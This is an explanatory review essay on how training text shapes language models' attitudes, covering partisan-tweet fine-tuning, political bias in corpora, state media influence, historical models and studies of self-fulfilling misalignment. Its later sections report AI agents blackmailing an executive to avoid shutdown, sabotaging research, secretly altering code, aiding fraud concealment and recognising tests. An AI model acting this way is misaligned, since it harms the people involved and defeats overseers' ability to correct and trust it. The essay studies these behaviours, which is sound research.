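### What a sentiment score misses

A sentence can be negative without being hostile. "They are starving" is probably sympathetic, and "They are poisonous" could be a factual warning about mushrooms. Similarly, some of what the study counts as ingroup solidarity could be advertising copy, because many websites use "We are" to introduce a business, usually in positive terms. One of the study's examples of a positive "we" sentence, from GPT-2, is about "a group of talented young people".

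Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis with ten other ways of scoring sentiment and got broadly similar results. This makes it less likely that the findings depend on the choice of classifier, but the alternatives also measure sentiment, so they would all make the same mistake about the mushrooms. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives a simplified view and is not meant to identify hostility in individual sentences.

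The researchers also searched two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, for sentences with the same openings, and analysed 25,395 of them. The chatbots were slightly less negative about "them" than the web corpora are, and the users were considerably more negative. An earlier version of the paper (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2023) reports the two collections separately, with odds ratios for negative "they" sentences of 1.40 for ChatGPT in WildChat and 1.78 for the 25 models in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

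Real conversations are a more realistic test than two-word prompts, but they make it harder to tell whether an attitude comes from the model or the user. For example, if a user wants help with a letter complaining about noisy neighbours, even an impartial assistant will write that they are noisy.

### Training on partisan tweets

In the stronger part of the study, Hu and colleagues further trained every model in the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families on tweets by American Republicans or Democrats. This training made one pass through the tweets and only taught the models to predict the next piece of text, so it resembled a short period of extra pretraining more than the training that turns a model into an assistant.

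All the models became more partisan. Before the extra training, the smallest GPT-2 generated "They are, however, capable of acting as an agent of change." After training on the Republican tweets, it generated "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America." After training on the Democratic tweets, it generated "They are just as despicable as Trump supporters."

Those last two sentences are plainly contemptuous, so the objection about mushrooms is weaker here. The odds ratio for negative "they" sentences rose from 1.83 to 6.50. The paper describes this as models becoming roughly five times more hostile, although the ratio itself rose to about three and a half times its earlier value. Ingroup solidarity also rose, but by less, because the models became less positive about everyone and "we" sentences lost less positivity than "they" sentences.

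#### The removal runs

Hu and colleagues then asked which tweets were responsible. They took the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and repeated the training with some sentences removed. They identified sentences that contained a "we" word or a "they" word and scored their sentiment with VADER, which uses a dictionary of positive and negative words. They then removed half or all of the positive "we" sentences, half or all of the negative "they" sentences, or half or all of both. Including one run on the full data, they trained the model seven ways.

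Removing half of either kind made little difference, but removing all of one kind reduced the bias further. Removing all of both kinds reduced the bias to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below it, and ingroup solidarity almost disappeared.

This is the best evidence in the study that hostile text makes a model write hostile text, because the training text changed while the starting model and training procedure stayed the same. It is also relevant to whether developers should filter their corpora.

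Removing half of the negative "they" sentences had a surprisingly weak effect, though. If a model simply learned how often "they" sentences are negative, this would halve the odds of it writing a negative one. There are at least two possible reasons the bias fell by less. VADER selected the sentences to remove, but a different classifier scored the results, so many sentences that the second classifier would classify as negative could have stayed in. Tweets that attacked "Democrats" or "Republicans" by name, without a "they" word, also stayed in. A model could learn contempt from those tweets and express it in a sentence that starts with "They are".

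The successful runs also need careful interpretation. The test was very close to the treatment, because the researchers removed negative sentences about "them" and then tested whether the model wrote such sentences. According to the earlier version of the paper, removing both kinds of sentence also removed GPT-2's general tendency to be positive, so part of the improvement came from the model writing less positively about "us". A test further from the deleted sentences, such as how the model describes a named opponent in a news story, would better show whether its attitude had changed.

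#### Is this a fair substitute for pretraining?

Hu and colleagues used further training because they could not afford to train a set of models from scratch. This probably exaggerates the effect compared with pretraining. The tweets were all partisan, whereas an ordinary corpus would mix them with cookery, sport and software manuals. The tweets were also the last text the models were trained on.

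The weighted average over personas suggests another difference, which is that the model's hostility may reflect a changed estimate of who is writing. A model just trained on partisan tweets is likely to predict another partisan tweet, and the prompt "They are" doesn't indicate any other kind of text. One test would be to give the same model an unrelated prompt, such as the first half of a bread recipe, and check whether it still mentions Democrats.

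The substitution could also hide effects, because pretraining on hostile text might build associations that a short period of training on tweets cannot. The experiment shows that text can quickly make a small model partisan, but it doesn't estimate how partisan a large model becomes when such text makes up a few per cent of its corpus.

### From opinions to decisions

An older experiment found smaller effects from similar training. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, assembled six corpora of similar size, one from news outlets and one from Reddit for each political leaning (left, center and right). They trained GPT-2 further on each corpus, and did the same with RoBERTa, which fills in missing words instead of continuing a text.

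They measured the results with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that scores economic and social views separately, each from −10 to 10. Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The most striking shift was in RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal) after training on left-leaning Reddit text. Most of the other shifts were small. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by an average of 1.60 points, and news text changed it by 0.64.

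Feng and colleagues also divided each corpus at 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump first became president, because political scientists had found that American polarisation rose after his election. In most cases, the model trained on the later text ended up further from the political centre. This suggests that a model's political leaning can reflect changes in the society that produced its corpus. The researchers worried that someone could use this kind of training to build an extremely partisan model, so they tried giving RoBERTa more partisan text and more passes through it, but this was not enough to push it to the extremes.

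These results don't show that the models learned to dislike anybody, because the political compass measures opinions, not affective polarisation. To avoid creating hateful models, the researchers had also used a classifier to remove potentially hateful text from all six corpora, so they tested only the effect of relatively civil partisanship.

The second half of the paper is more relevant to how a system treats people. Feng and colleagues took the four left- and right-leaning versions of RoBERTa and trained each of them to detect hate speech, with the same labelled examples for all four. This is the sort of design that can isolate the influence of a corpus, because only the earlier partisan reading differed. Overall accuracy barely changed. The differences appeared when the researchers broke the results down by the group under attack:

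| Earlier reading | Hate against LGBTQ+ people | Hate against white people | Hate against men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 90.19 | 86.22 | 85.63 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.96 | 85.13 | 86.20 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.91 | 86.35 | 86.93 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.43 | 86.86 | 83.69 |

The left-leaning versions were better at recognising attacks on LGBTQ+ people, and the right-leaning ones were slightly better at recognising attacks on white people. The paper reports that the right-leaning versions were also better with attacks on men, but they had both the best and the worst score in that category. The gaps are mostly a point or two out of 100.

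These effects are small, but they change decisions. Unlike an insulting completion of "They are", a hate-speech detector's output can determine which posts a website removes. The experiment also shows that the effects of different early training data can survive identical later training, at least when the later training is for a narrow task. It doesn't show what an agent would do, because a detector only sorts posts into two categories, while an agent with a moderator's account can choose whom to warn, what to write and when to leave people alone.

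### Do a model's opinions match its corpus?

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied the pretraining corpora of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose training data do not overlap. They sampled between about 175,000 and 474,000 documents from each corpus and had other language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

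On average, about 5.4% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right, which suggests how much Hu and colleagues' tweets differed from a real corpus. Every corpus had more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, with ratios ranging from 1.66 to 2.55.

The researchers then looked at eight policy issues, including migration, welfare, the environment, and law and order. For each issue they gave the corpus a score:

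corpus stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

If 60 documents support a generous welfare state and 40 oppose it, the score is 0.2. The models got comparable scores based on their answers to 239 statements taken from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. Each model answered each statement 2,160 times, in 72 wordings, because small changes in wording can change a model's answer.

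Across seven model-dataset pairs, the average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. The base models already showed most of the pattern. The documents' overall stance and the models' opinions were both weakest on law and order.

Even a correlation of 0.88 is imprecise here, because each correlation is based on only eight points. Falcon 2's correlation was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia's was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because the model gave so many invalid answers. Five of the seven pairings involve some version of OLMo 3, so they are far from independent.

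The bigger difficulty is that the corpora resemble one another. Their stances on the eight issues had an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would agree with almost any of them. OLMo 3's base model had a correlation of 0.92 with its main pretraining corpus. Take some other corpus that correlates with that one at 0.96. The lowest correlation the model could possibly have with this second corpus, which it has never read, is:

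0.92 × 0.96 − √((1 − 0.92²)(1 − 0.96²)) ≈ 0.77

A high correlation is therefore poor evidence that a model's opinions came from its own corpus in particular. The corpus very likely still has some influence, since a base model learns only from its corpus. It remains unclear how much a model's opinions would change if someone changed the corpus, and Ceron and colleagues say explicitly that this cannot be determined from their correlations.

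Their scores, like the political compass, measure opinions on policy. Testing the role-model claim in the same way would require scoring both the documents and the models for contempt towards the other camp.

### State media in the corpus

A 2026 study in Nature by Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues at five American universities includes an intervention, which correlational evidence lacks. The study, described in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*, examined whether a government that controls its press also influences language models, even without intending to.

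Researchers first searched a large public training dataset for state-coordinated Chinese news. More than 3.1 million documents shared substantial phrasing with it, about 1.64% of the Chinese-language part and over 40 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned Chinese political leaders or institutions, the share reached 23%. Other websites had copied the wording, so only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. A developer who blocked those sites would have missed most of the matching documents.

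The researchers then trained a small open model further on scripted state news. It gave a more favourable answer to political questions than the unmodified model nearly 80% of the time. Training on scripted news had a larger effect than training on either unscripted Chinese news or general Chinese text from the web, so the model was not just learning to write more like a Chinese newspaper.

Commercial developers do not let outsiders retrain their models or inspect their corpora, so the researchers used language as an indirect test. If Chinese state media had influenced a commercial chatbot, the influence should be strongest in Chinese. The researchers asked the same political questions about China in Chinese and in English, and human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, the raters' choices were no different from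 chance. In a comparison of 37 countries, models also gave more favourable answers about governments with tight control of the media when the question was in the national language, though the researchers note that this result is only a correlation.

Together with the partisan tweets, this is fairly strong evidence that text can change which side a model favours. It is also closer to the role-model claim than Ceron and colleagues' study, since praise for a government is an attitude towards a group and its leaders. But the researchers measured how favourable the answers were to China, and flattering state media made them more favourable. That is nearer to ingroup solidarity than to outgroup hostility. War propaganda might teach a model to despise the enemy in the same way, but testing that would need a separate experiment.

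The retraining also has the same limitation as Hu and colleagues' experiment, because it trained an existing small model on additional documents. This is partly offset by the language test, which found a difference in the expected direction in commercial models that had been through ordinary pretraining, although nobody outside the companies knows exactly what those models were trained on.

### Models that have read only old text

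A few researchers have recently trained models from scratch on only historical documents. These models are useful here because many attitudes common in print a century ago would now shock most readers. Asking a modern model to play a Victorian is a poor substitute. In *Chronologic*, a test of how well models represent the past, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) warn that this will produce stilted references to propriety, and that people in 1876 differed from one another as much as people do now.

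The most informative measurements of prejudice come from models trained on Polish text. Kocur (2026, *Wieszcz-XIX*) trained three small base models on about 3.1 billion words printed between 1800 and 1918, mostly in newspapers and other periodicals. Polish publications of that period contained a great deal of antisemitic, nationalist and misogynist writing.

When Kocur gave the two larger models the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", both continued it as an antisemitic newspaper column. The medium-sized model's column featured a stock villain of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The largest model's column imitated demographic writing, with invented statistics that contradicted each other within three lines.

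With the opening "We are informed from Warsaw that", the largest model wrote a birth notice.

A model that predicts old newspapers well would be more likely to produce antisemitic text when writing a column about "the Jewish question" than when writing a report from Warsaw, because columnists who wrote about "the Jewish question" were often antisemites, while anyone could have written the report. Such a column shows that the model can depict the prejudice, but only neutral prompts can show whether the model is disposed to it.

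Kocur therefore ran a larger test with neutral prompts, taken from documents that did not mention any national, ethnic or religious group. The largest model produced 2,577 continuations, of which 320 (12.42%) mentioned such a group. Kocur read 32 of these 320, in random order, and judged three of them prejudiced. If that sample is representative, a little over 1% of all the continuations were prejudiced, but with only three cases, the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 3%.

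Automated judging would have allowed a much larger sample, but it was unreliable. When five modern language models applied Kocur's written criterion to an earlier version of the flagged passages, the highest rate of prejudice they reported was 6.3 times the lowest. Any study that uses one model to grade another's hostility could have the same problem.

The model rarely expressed prejudice in neutral contexts, even though its corpus contained plenty of it. The same count for the original newspapers would help show whether the model was more or less prejudiced than its sources. If 1% of their neutral passages were also prejudiced, the model would match them. A rate of 5% would make the model milder than its sources, and a rate of 0.1% would make it considerably worse.

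#### Talkie-1930 and TypewriterLM

English-language models of this kind are much larger, but their prejudice is less well documented. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents Talkie-1930, a "vintage" language model with 13 billion parameters, trained only on text published before 1931. In *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), 121 people in Britain and the United States talked to its chat version, and another 119 talked to GPT-5.5, a modern model. Participants predicted how their model would complete sentences, such as one about a married woman who takes a paid job when her husband can already support the household.

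Participants rated how much people of a century ago valued being kind, honest and good, both before and after talking with a model. Among those who used Talkie, the rating fell from 5.49 out of 7 to 4.66, while in the GPT-5.5 group it hardly moved, from 5.54 to 5.39. Talkie evidently said things that lowered people's opinion of the past. But the researchers had chosen morally contested topics, and participants often went on to ask about race, homosexuality and women's rights. The experiment measured participants' reactions, not how often Talkie disparages people when nobody has raised the subject.

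In those chats, participants often challenged Talkie on the gap between its support for equality in the abstract and its judgements about particular groups. The model may have learned this inconsistency from writers before 1931, who were capable of it too. Or the inconsistency may come from the training that turned Talkie into a chatbot, which used modern language models. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Language Model from 1913* that such methods inevitably bring in modern ways of speaking and behaving. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by giving the base model the same questions, phrased as text for it to continue.

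Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem in their own model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a corpus that ends in 1913. In its assistant training, the replies could use only words from a historical source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". That makes the model better suited to studying old attitudes, but they have not yet used it for that. They tested its knowledge and reasoning, and their only comment on prejudice is that the output may offend modern readers. Almost 98% of the corpus is digitised books from Harvard's library, so TypewriterLM's output might also be politer than that of a model trained on newspapers from the same period.

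Yakura and colleagues point out that the surviving written record over-represents educated and well-connected people, and that a model trained on it extends what those people wrote rather than showing what everyone believed. This limits the use of these models as evidence about the past. It matters less for the role-model claim, which is about text in the first place.

Talkie's makers have also released a twin model with the same architecture and training budget, but trained on the modern web. Underwood and colleagues tested the base versions of both on passages from 1831 to 1930 with a phrase or sentence missing. Talkie-1930 selected the authentic wording 39.5% of the time and its twin 18.2%, so the choice of corpus made a large difference to how often each model matched the period's wording. Giving both models thousands of neutral openings and counting the contemptuous continuations would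 come close to the clean test of the first link, though the two corpora differ in subject and style as well as in how they treat outsiders.

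## Do stories about AI characters change how AI agents act?

Researchers have come much closer to cleanly testing the effect of text about AI systems than the effect of text about human hostility. A web corpus includes stories about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, news about chatbots, and essays on how AI might escape human control. When developers tell a model that it is an AI, it may treat such text as a description of the character it should play. If the model then acts against what its developers intend, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown, researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

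### Four models and a two-choice test

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Each model learned from 500 billion tokens of general web text, then from 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. Training a model this size from scratch costs about $35,000, so the researchers could afford to vary the training corpus.

The researchers trained a baseline model on an ordinary corpus and another model on a filtered version of the same corpus. They filtered out documents that contained certain terms, such as "HAL 9000" or "OpenAI", or certain combinations, such as a mention of a robot and a word like "kills" or "deceives". They wanted the word list to catch all 230 documents in a hand-labelled sample that showed AI misbehaving or other non-human minds in conflict with people. The final list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining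 data, which they replaced by repeating documents from the rest.

The list removed much more than science fiction. It included "transformer", which is a type of neural network but also a piece of electrical equipment, and it removed articles on software, biology and the military. The comparison with the baseline therefore doesn't isolate the effect of how text portrays AI. But ordinary flame wars and war propaganda stayed in unless they contained the listed terms, so all four models were trained on roughly the same amount of text about human conflict.

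The remaining two models were trained on the unfiltered corpus plus extra documents, which made up about 1% of their training text. Raising the share of one kind of text is called upsampling. Language models wrote these documents from the test questions. For each of 2,671 questions, they produced an average of 2,780 documents in which an AI faced a similar dilemma and chose badly, and 2,815 in which it chose well. One model was trained on the documents about badly behaved AIs and the other on those about well-behaved AIs. Each document explained why the AI had avoided the alternative. The documents took the form of research papers, news reports, lectures, film plots and science fiction, so "stories" is a loose name for them.

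In a typical test question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The model picks one of two answers, and the researchers averaged the results over four wordings and both orders of the answers. They generated no documents for another 1,503 questions, based on a textbook, so they could test whether an effect spreads beyond the dilemmas in the added text.

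The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The last two columns are for the same models after post-training, with no instructions except how to answer.

| Text about AI in the corpus | Base model, main questions | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, main questions | After post-training, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
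| Extra documents about bad AIs | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Extra documents about good AIs | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Among the base models, the documents about good AIs had by far the largest effect, and that effect also appeared on the held-out questions. Filtering helped too. The documents about bad AIs raised the rate by only six points on the main questions and not at all on the held-out ones.

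The baseline's 45% is close to the 50% that a model would score by guessing at random, or by always picking the first answer, since the researchers presented the answers in both orders. Its score therefore suggests that it had learned little about what an AI ought to do, rather than that it had a settled tendency to misbehave. The baseline also had the strongest habit of choosing by position, which could account for some of the gap between it and the other models.

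The test is also easy for a capable model. GPT-5.2 gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Tice and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the questions measure obvious forms of misalignment. But choosing between two written options is very different from taking actions, and models of this size are too weak for realistic tests of agents.

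### After post-training, the model that read about bad AIs improved most

Tice and colleagues post-trained all four models in the same way, first on about two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse replies. The model trained on text about good AIs kept most of its advantage. When the instructions called it a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, it made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. Filtering lost most of its benefit on the main questions, as the gap between the filtered model and the baseline shrank from 14 points to 4.

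The model trained on text about bad AIs did better than both the baseline and the filtered model on both sets of questions. With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" instruction, its rate on the main questions was 21%. This doesn't fit the theory well, because if badly behaved role models simply produced a badly behaved assistant, this model should have been the worst of the four.

Tice and colleagues suggest that including text about bad behaviour early in training may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. Similarly, a new bank clerk who has studied a hundred frauds is easier to train in fraud prevention than one who has never heard of any.

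Timing also matters, though. Text about bad AIs seems to have made the finished assistant better when it was spread throughout training, but worse when it came only near the end. The researchers trained other versions on this text only during midtraining, or only in a final billion tokens after it. These versions got about an eleventh as much of the added text. Yet as base models they made misaligned choices 67% and 73.5% of the time on the main questions, and after post-training the rates were still 45% and 46%, well above the baseline's 35%.

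During the first part of midtraining, misaligned choices fell substantially in the model trained on documents about bad AIs from the start, although the proportion of such documents hadn't changed. Nobody has a good explanation for this, and the researchers found no obvious mistake in their set-up that would account for it. They could afford only one training run per model, so their error bars cover changes in the wording of the questions but not variation between training runs.

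Good pretraining data did not protect the models from bad later training either. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the four finished assistants on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, and none of the four corpora consistently protected against this.

### Actual fiction worked less well

The researchers also added a kindly AI to public-domain fiction, giving Huckleberry Finn, for instance, a happy and steadfast AI companion. Midtraining on these stories worked much less well than midtraining on documents written from the test questions.

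One possible reason for the difference is that novels spend most of their words on scenery, plot and other characters. Another is that the more successful documents were very close to the test, so a model trained on them had already seen 2,800 accounts of AIs making the right choice in nearly the same dilemma. Tice and colleagues accept that this similarity may be the main reason. The held-out questions make pure memorisation unlikely, but they cover the same family of risks.

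Another set of stories was about a virtuous character known only by an invented symbol. A model trained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the baseline when the prompt identified it as that character. This hints that a model can learn from stories about any character it is later asked to play, but the evidence is weak because this model's corpus had also been through the filter, and the filter alone reduces misaligned choices.

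### The blackmail test

Anthropic's work on this question started from an agent's behavior in a scenario that The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) outlines. Kyle Johnson, an executive at the fictional company Summit Bridge, is about to shut down an AI that monitors the company's email. The AI learns from the inbox that Johnson is having an affair, which it could use to threaten him.

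Anthropic published this test in 2025, along with others in which an agent could gain by behaving badly. It found that models from many developers sometimes failed these tests, and that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for this conduct. Training meant to make Claude behave well could have accidentally rewarded it. Training meant to make Claude more capable could have had a harmful side effect. Or the safety training could have left a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave.

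Kutasov and colleagues came to favour a gap in safety training as the explanation for Claude's behaviour. Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats in which the model used no tools, a very different situation from that of an agent with access to a company's email. They think that Claude took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go.

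They tested this by changing the AI's name. In a related scenario, where an agent can sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt gave it another name, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had shaped a character called Claude, and that the model relied more on its pretraining data when it played a different character.

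Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for the public, describes another check, in which the company ran a scaled-down version of its post-training on a smaller model, using mostly safety-related data. Misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off early, so this training did not cause the problem but did little to fix it.

### Examples, reasons and stories

The researchers first tried training on situations much like the tests. They had Claude respond to thousands of scenarios in which it could reach its goal unethically, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it declined to. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts reduced its average misbehaviour rate from 22% to 15% across three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

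That is a small improvement for so much training on the right answer. The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to be transparent and to respect established rules, and deleted the instructions before training. The new responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, whereas many of the earlier ones had ignored the temptation. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. Claude made the right choice in both sets of transcripts, so the improvement came from something else in the responses. The stated reasons are the most likely cause, although the extra instructions could have changed other things too.

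Another dataset, in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice, worked even better for its size. In one example, a security specialist for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the results as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

The evidence above comes from post-training on conversations. To test the effect of stories, the researchers had Claude write fiction in which an AI lives up to Claude's constitution, along with blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents about the constitution. Anthropic wrote the constitution to set out how Claude should think and behave. The researchers trained a base model further on this material, then briefly gave it ordinary chat training. Training on a large set of these documents, with an emphasis on positive stories,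 reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

About 12,000 of the stories portrayed an AI with what Kutasov and colleagues call good mental health. It set boundaries, coped with self-criticism and stayed calm. Many of these stories were about ordinary but difficult conversations with users, and the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Adding them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content mattered, or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

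Fiction helped Anthropic much more than it helped Tice and colleagues. Anthropic's models are more capable, and its stories described the AI's thoughts and reasons, while the AI in Tice and colleagues' fiction was often a minor character. Either difference could explain why the results differed, but neither team tested these explanations.

The benefit of the documents lasted through later reward training, but that training was also aimed at preventing harm. Later training that conflicts with such documents can far outweigh them. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who choose trading ships according to a charter rather than by price. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the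 charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

### Was science fiction really to blame?

Anthropic's public explanation went beyond what its experiments showed. In a statement on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company said it believes Claude's blackmail threats came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The Next Web dropped "believe" from its headline and narrowed the internet text to stories.

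Kutasov and colleagues tested what happens when a model reads additional documents about good AIs. Nobody pretrained a version of Claude without the stories about bad AIs, so they didn't test the effect of removing those. The additional documents helped, but that doesn't show that the bad stories caused the problem, because good stories could help even if themodel's behavior had another cause.

The other evidence is also indirect. The name test suggests that Claude relied on something other than its safety training, but it doesn't show which part of the corpus that was. The scaled-down post-training run contained mostly safety data, so it can't rule out that rewards for completing other kinds of task taught Claude to put its goal first.

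The experiment also can't distinguish the effect of good AI characters from the effect of training on more text about AI and ethics, because the model that blackmailed in 65% of cases was trained on no additional documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) suggests that this matters. The company trained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about good AIs, a second copy on their documents about bad AIs, and a third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

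In a version of the blackmail scenario, the model trained on documents about good AIs behaved best, but the one trained on documents about bad AIs also did better than the one trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making AI misbehaviour more prominent, however the AIs in them behaved. If so, stories about bad AIs might also have produced some of the improvement Anthropic saw.

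OpenAI's results are less encouraging about agents in general. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together. On tests where they worked as agents, for example on coding tasks that can't be completed without cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI used only one kind of document and calls the experiments preliminary, so they don't refute Anthropic's results. But OpenAI's results do show that an effect on a model's choices in written dilemmas may not extend to what it does with tools.

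The best evidence that negative text about AI does harm is still Tice and colleagues' experiment, in which a model trained with that text filtered out made fewer misaligned choices than the baseline. But the experiment used a small model and a two-choice test, and the benefit was much smaller after post-training. The result makes Anthropic's explanation for the blackmail plausible but doesn't confirm it.

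#### The perfect scores

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but these scores are less informative than they sound. Kutasov and colleagues say that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on similar scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in less familiar situations much more often than later models did. Anthropic adds in a footnote that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was well under 1% rather than exactly zero, and that newer models' pretraining data may have included information about the test.

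Haiku 4.5 also often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic says in the model's system card (the safety report published with it) that it therefore doesn't trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind (quoted by software developer Simon Willison, 2025). Newer models from several developers can still misbehave in other simulations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that secretly changed code or helped a user conceal fraud.

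### From AI characters to people in conflict

These experiments make one part of the role-model claim more credible. Text that a base model is trained on can change how the finished assistant behaves, even if the text contains no user or assistant. There is no obvious reason this would be true only of text about AI. Timing might also matter for other kinds of text, in which case partisan writing concentrated late in training would have more effect than the same amount spread throughout.

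The size of the effect probably would not carry over to human conflict. The prompts in Tice and colleagues' test told the base models that they were AIs, and the added documents were about how AIs behave, whereas the cycle-lane thread isn't about AIs. Detailed accounts of AIs facing dilemmas are also rare in an ordinary corpus, so adding 1% is a big change, but human conflict is already common there, so another 1% might make little difference to its share.

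The main results also don't cover contempt for a group of people. Most of Tice and colleagues' questions are about deceiving developers, gaining power or avoiding control. Even the blackmail need not involve hostility. In a sample of the model's reasoning that Kutasov and colleagues published, the reasons given are that its goal is to serve American interests, that being shut down would prevent this, and that the affair is its most effective leverage. Nothing in the sample expresses dislike of Johnson. An agent that stopped blackmailing people could therefore still moderate a forum unfairly.

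The part of Tice and colleagues' study closest to ordinary human conflict is a personality questionnaire. One question asks whether it is acceptable to destroy someone's business as payback for damage to one's own, with answers ranging from talking the matter over to spreading rumours. Base models trained on extra documents about good AIs scored lower on psychopathy and Machiavellianism than the baseline, even though those documents were about the risks of advanced AI. What models learn about how AIs treat their developers may therefore partly carry over to their answers about how people should treat one another. However, post-training removed most of the differences between the models on these traits.

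Text about humans may also have contributed to the blackmail. In the constitution, Anthropic says that it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts because Claude was trained on human text. Many novels and court reports describe people who discover an affair and use it for blackmail. If Claude treated the Summit Bridge emails as the beginning of a drama, it could have continued the plot the way a thriller with no AI characters would. Tice and colleagues' filter would remove most stories about AI from the corpus but leave most thrillers. Running the blackmail test on a model trained on the filtered corpus, and large enough to work as an agent, would help show which kind of story mattered.

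## How much of this survives post-training?

Post-training has up to three parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In preference training, it learns from pairs of replies in which a person or another model has marked one as better. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers choose examples and scores that favour helpful answers, a polite tone and refusals of dangerous requests. Little of this deals directly with what a model learned from forum quarrels, so post-training could remove a hostile attitude, hide it or leave it unchanged.

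A formula helps to tell these outcomes apart. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, use it to describe the ideal result of a common kind of reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies but penalises the model for straying from its starting point:

P(reply) after training ∝ P(reply) before training × exp(reward / β)

β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward multiplies the odds of a civil reply by 20. On an ordinary prompt where the base model would be hostile 16% of the time, the odds of hostility fall from 16:84 to 16:1,680, which lowers the rate to about 1%. In a vicious thread where the base model would be hostile 95% of the time, the same reward only lowers the rate to 49%. A much larger reward would suppress hostility in both cases.

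Politeness training can also leave a bias unchanged. Suppose a base model moderating the cycle-lane thread is three times as likely to delete a cyclist's post as an equally rude one from a driver. If raters judge only the wording of its deletion notices, and the notices are equally polite, both deletions get the same reward and the ratio stays at three to one.

### Post-trained models are worse at predicting how people fight

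People bluff, retaliate and hold out for better offers, while raters tend to prefer cooperative and fair replies. Shapira and colleagues therefore expected post-training to make models worse at predicting what people do. They compared 120 pairs of open-weight models, each a base model and its post-trained version, on 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games. For each decision, they gave the model the rules and the history so far, then recorded the probability it assigned to each option, such as "accept" or "reject". They counted a model as the better predictor in its pair if its probabilities correlated more closely with people's choices.

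The table counts the pairs in which each model did better, leaving out pairs that gave unreliable answers or in which both models predicted poorly.

| Decisions to predict | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 75 | 4 |
| Whether to trust a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes | 81 | 13 |
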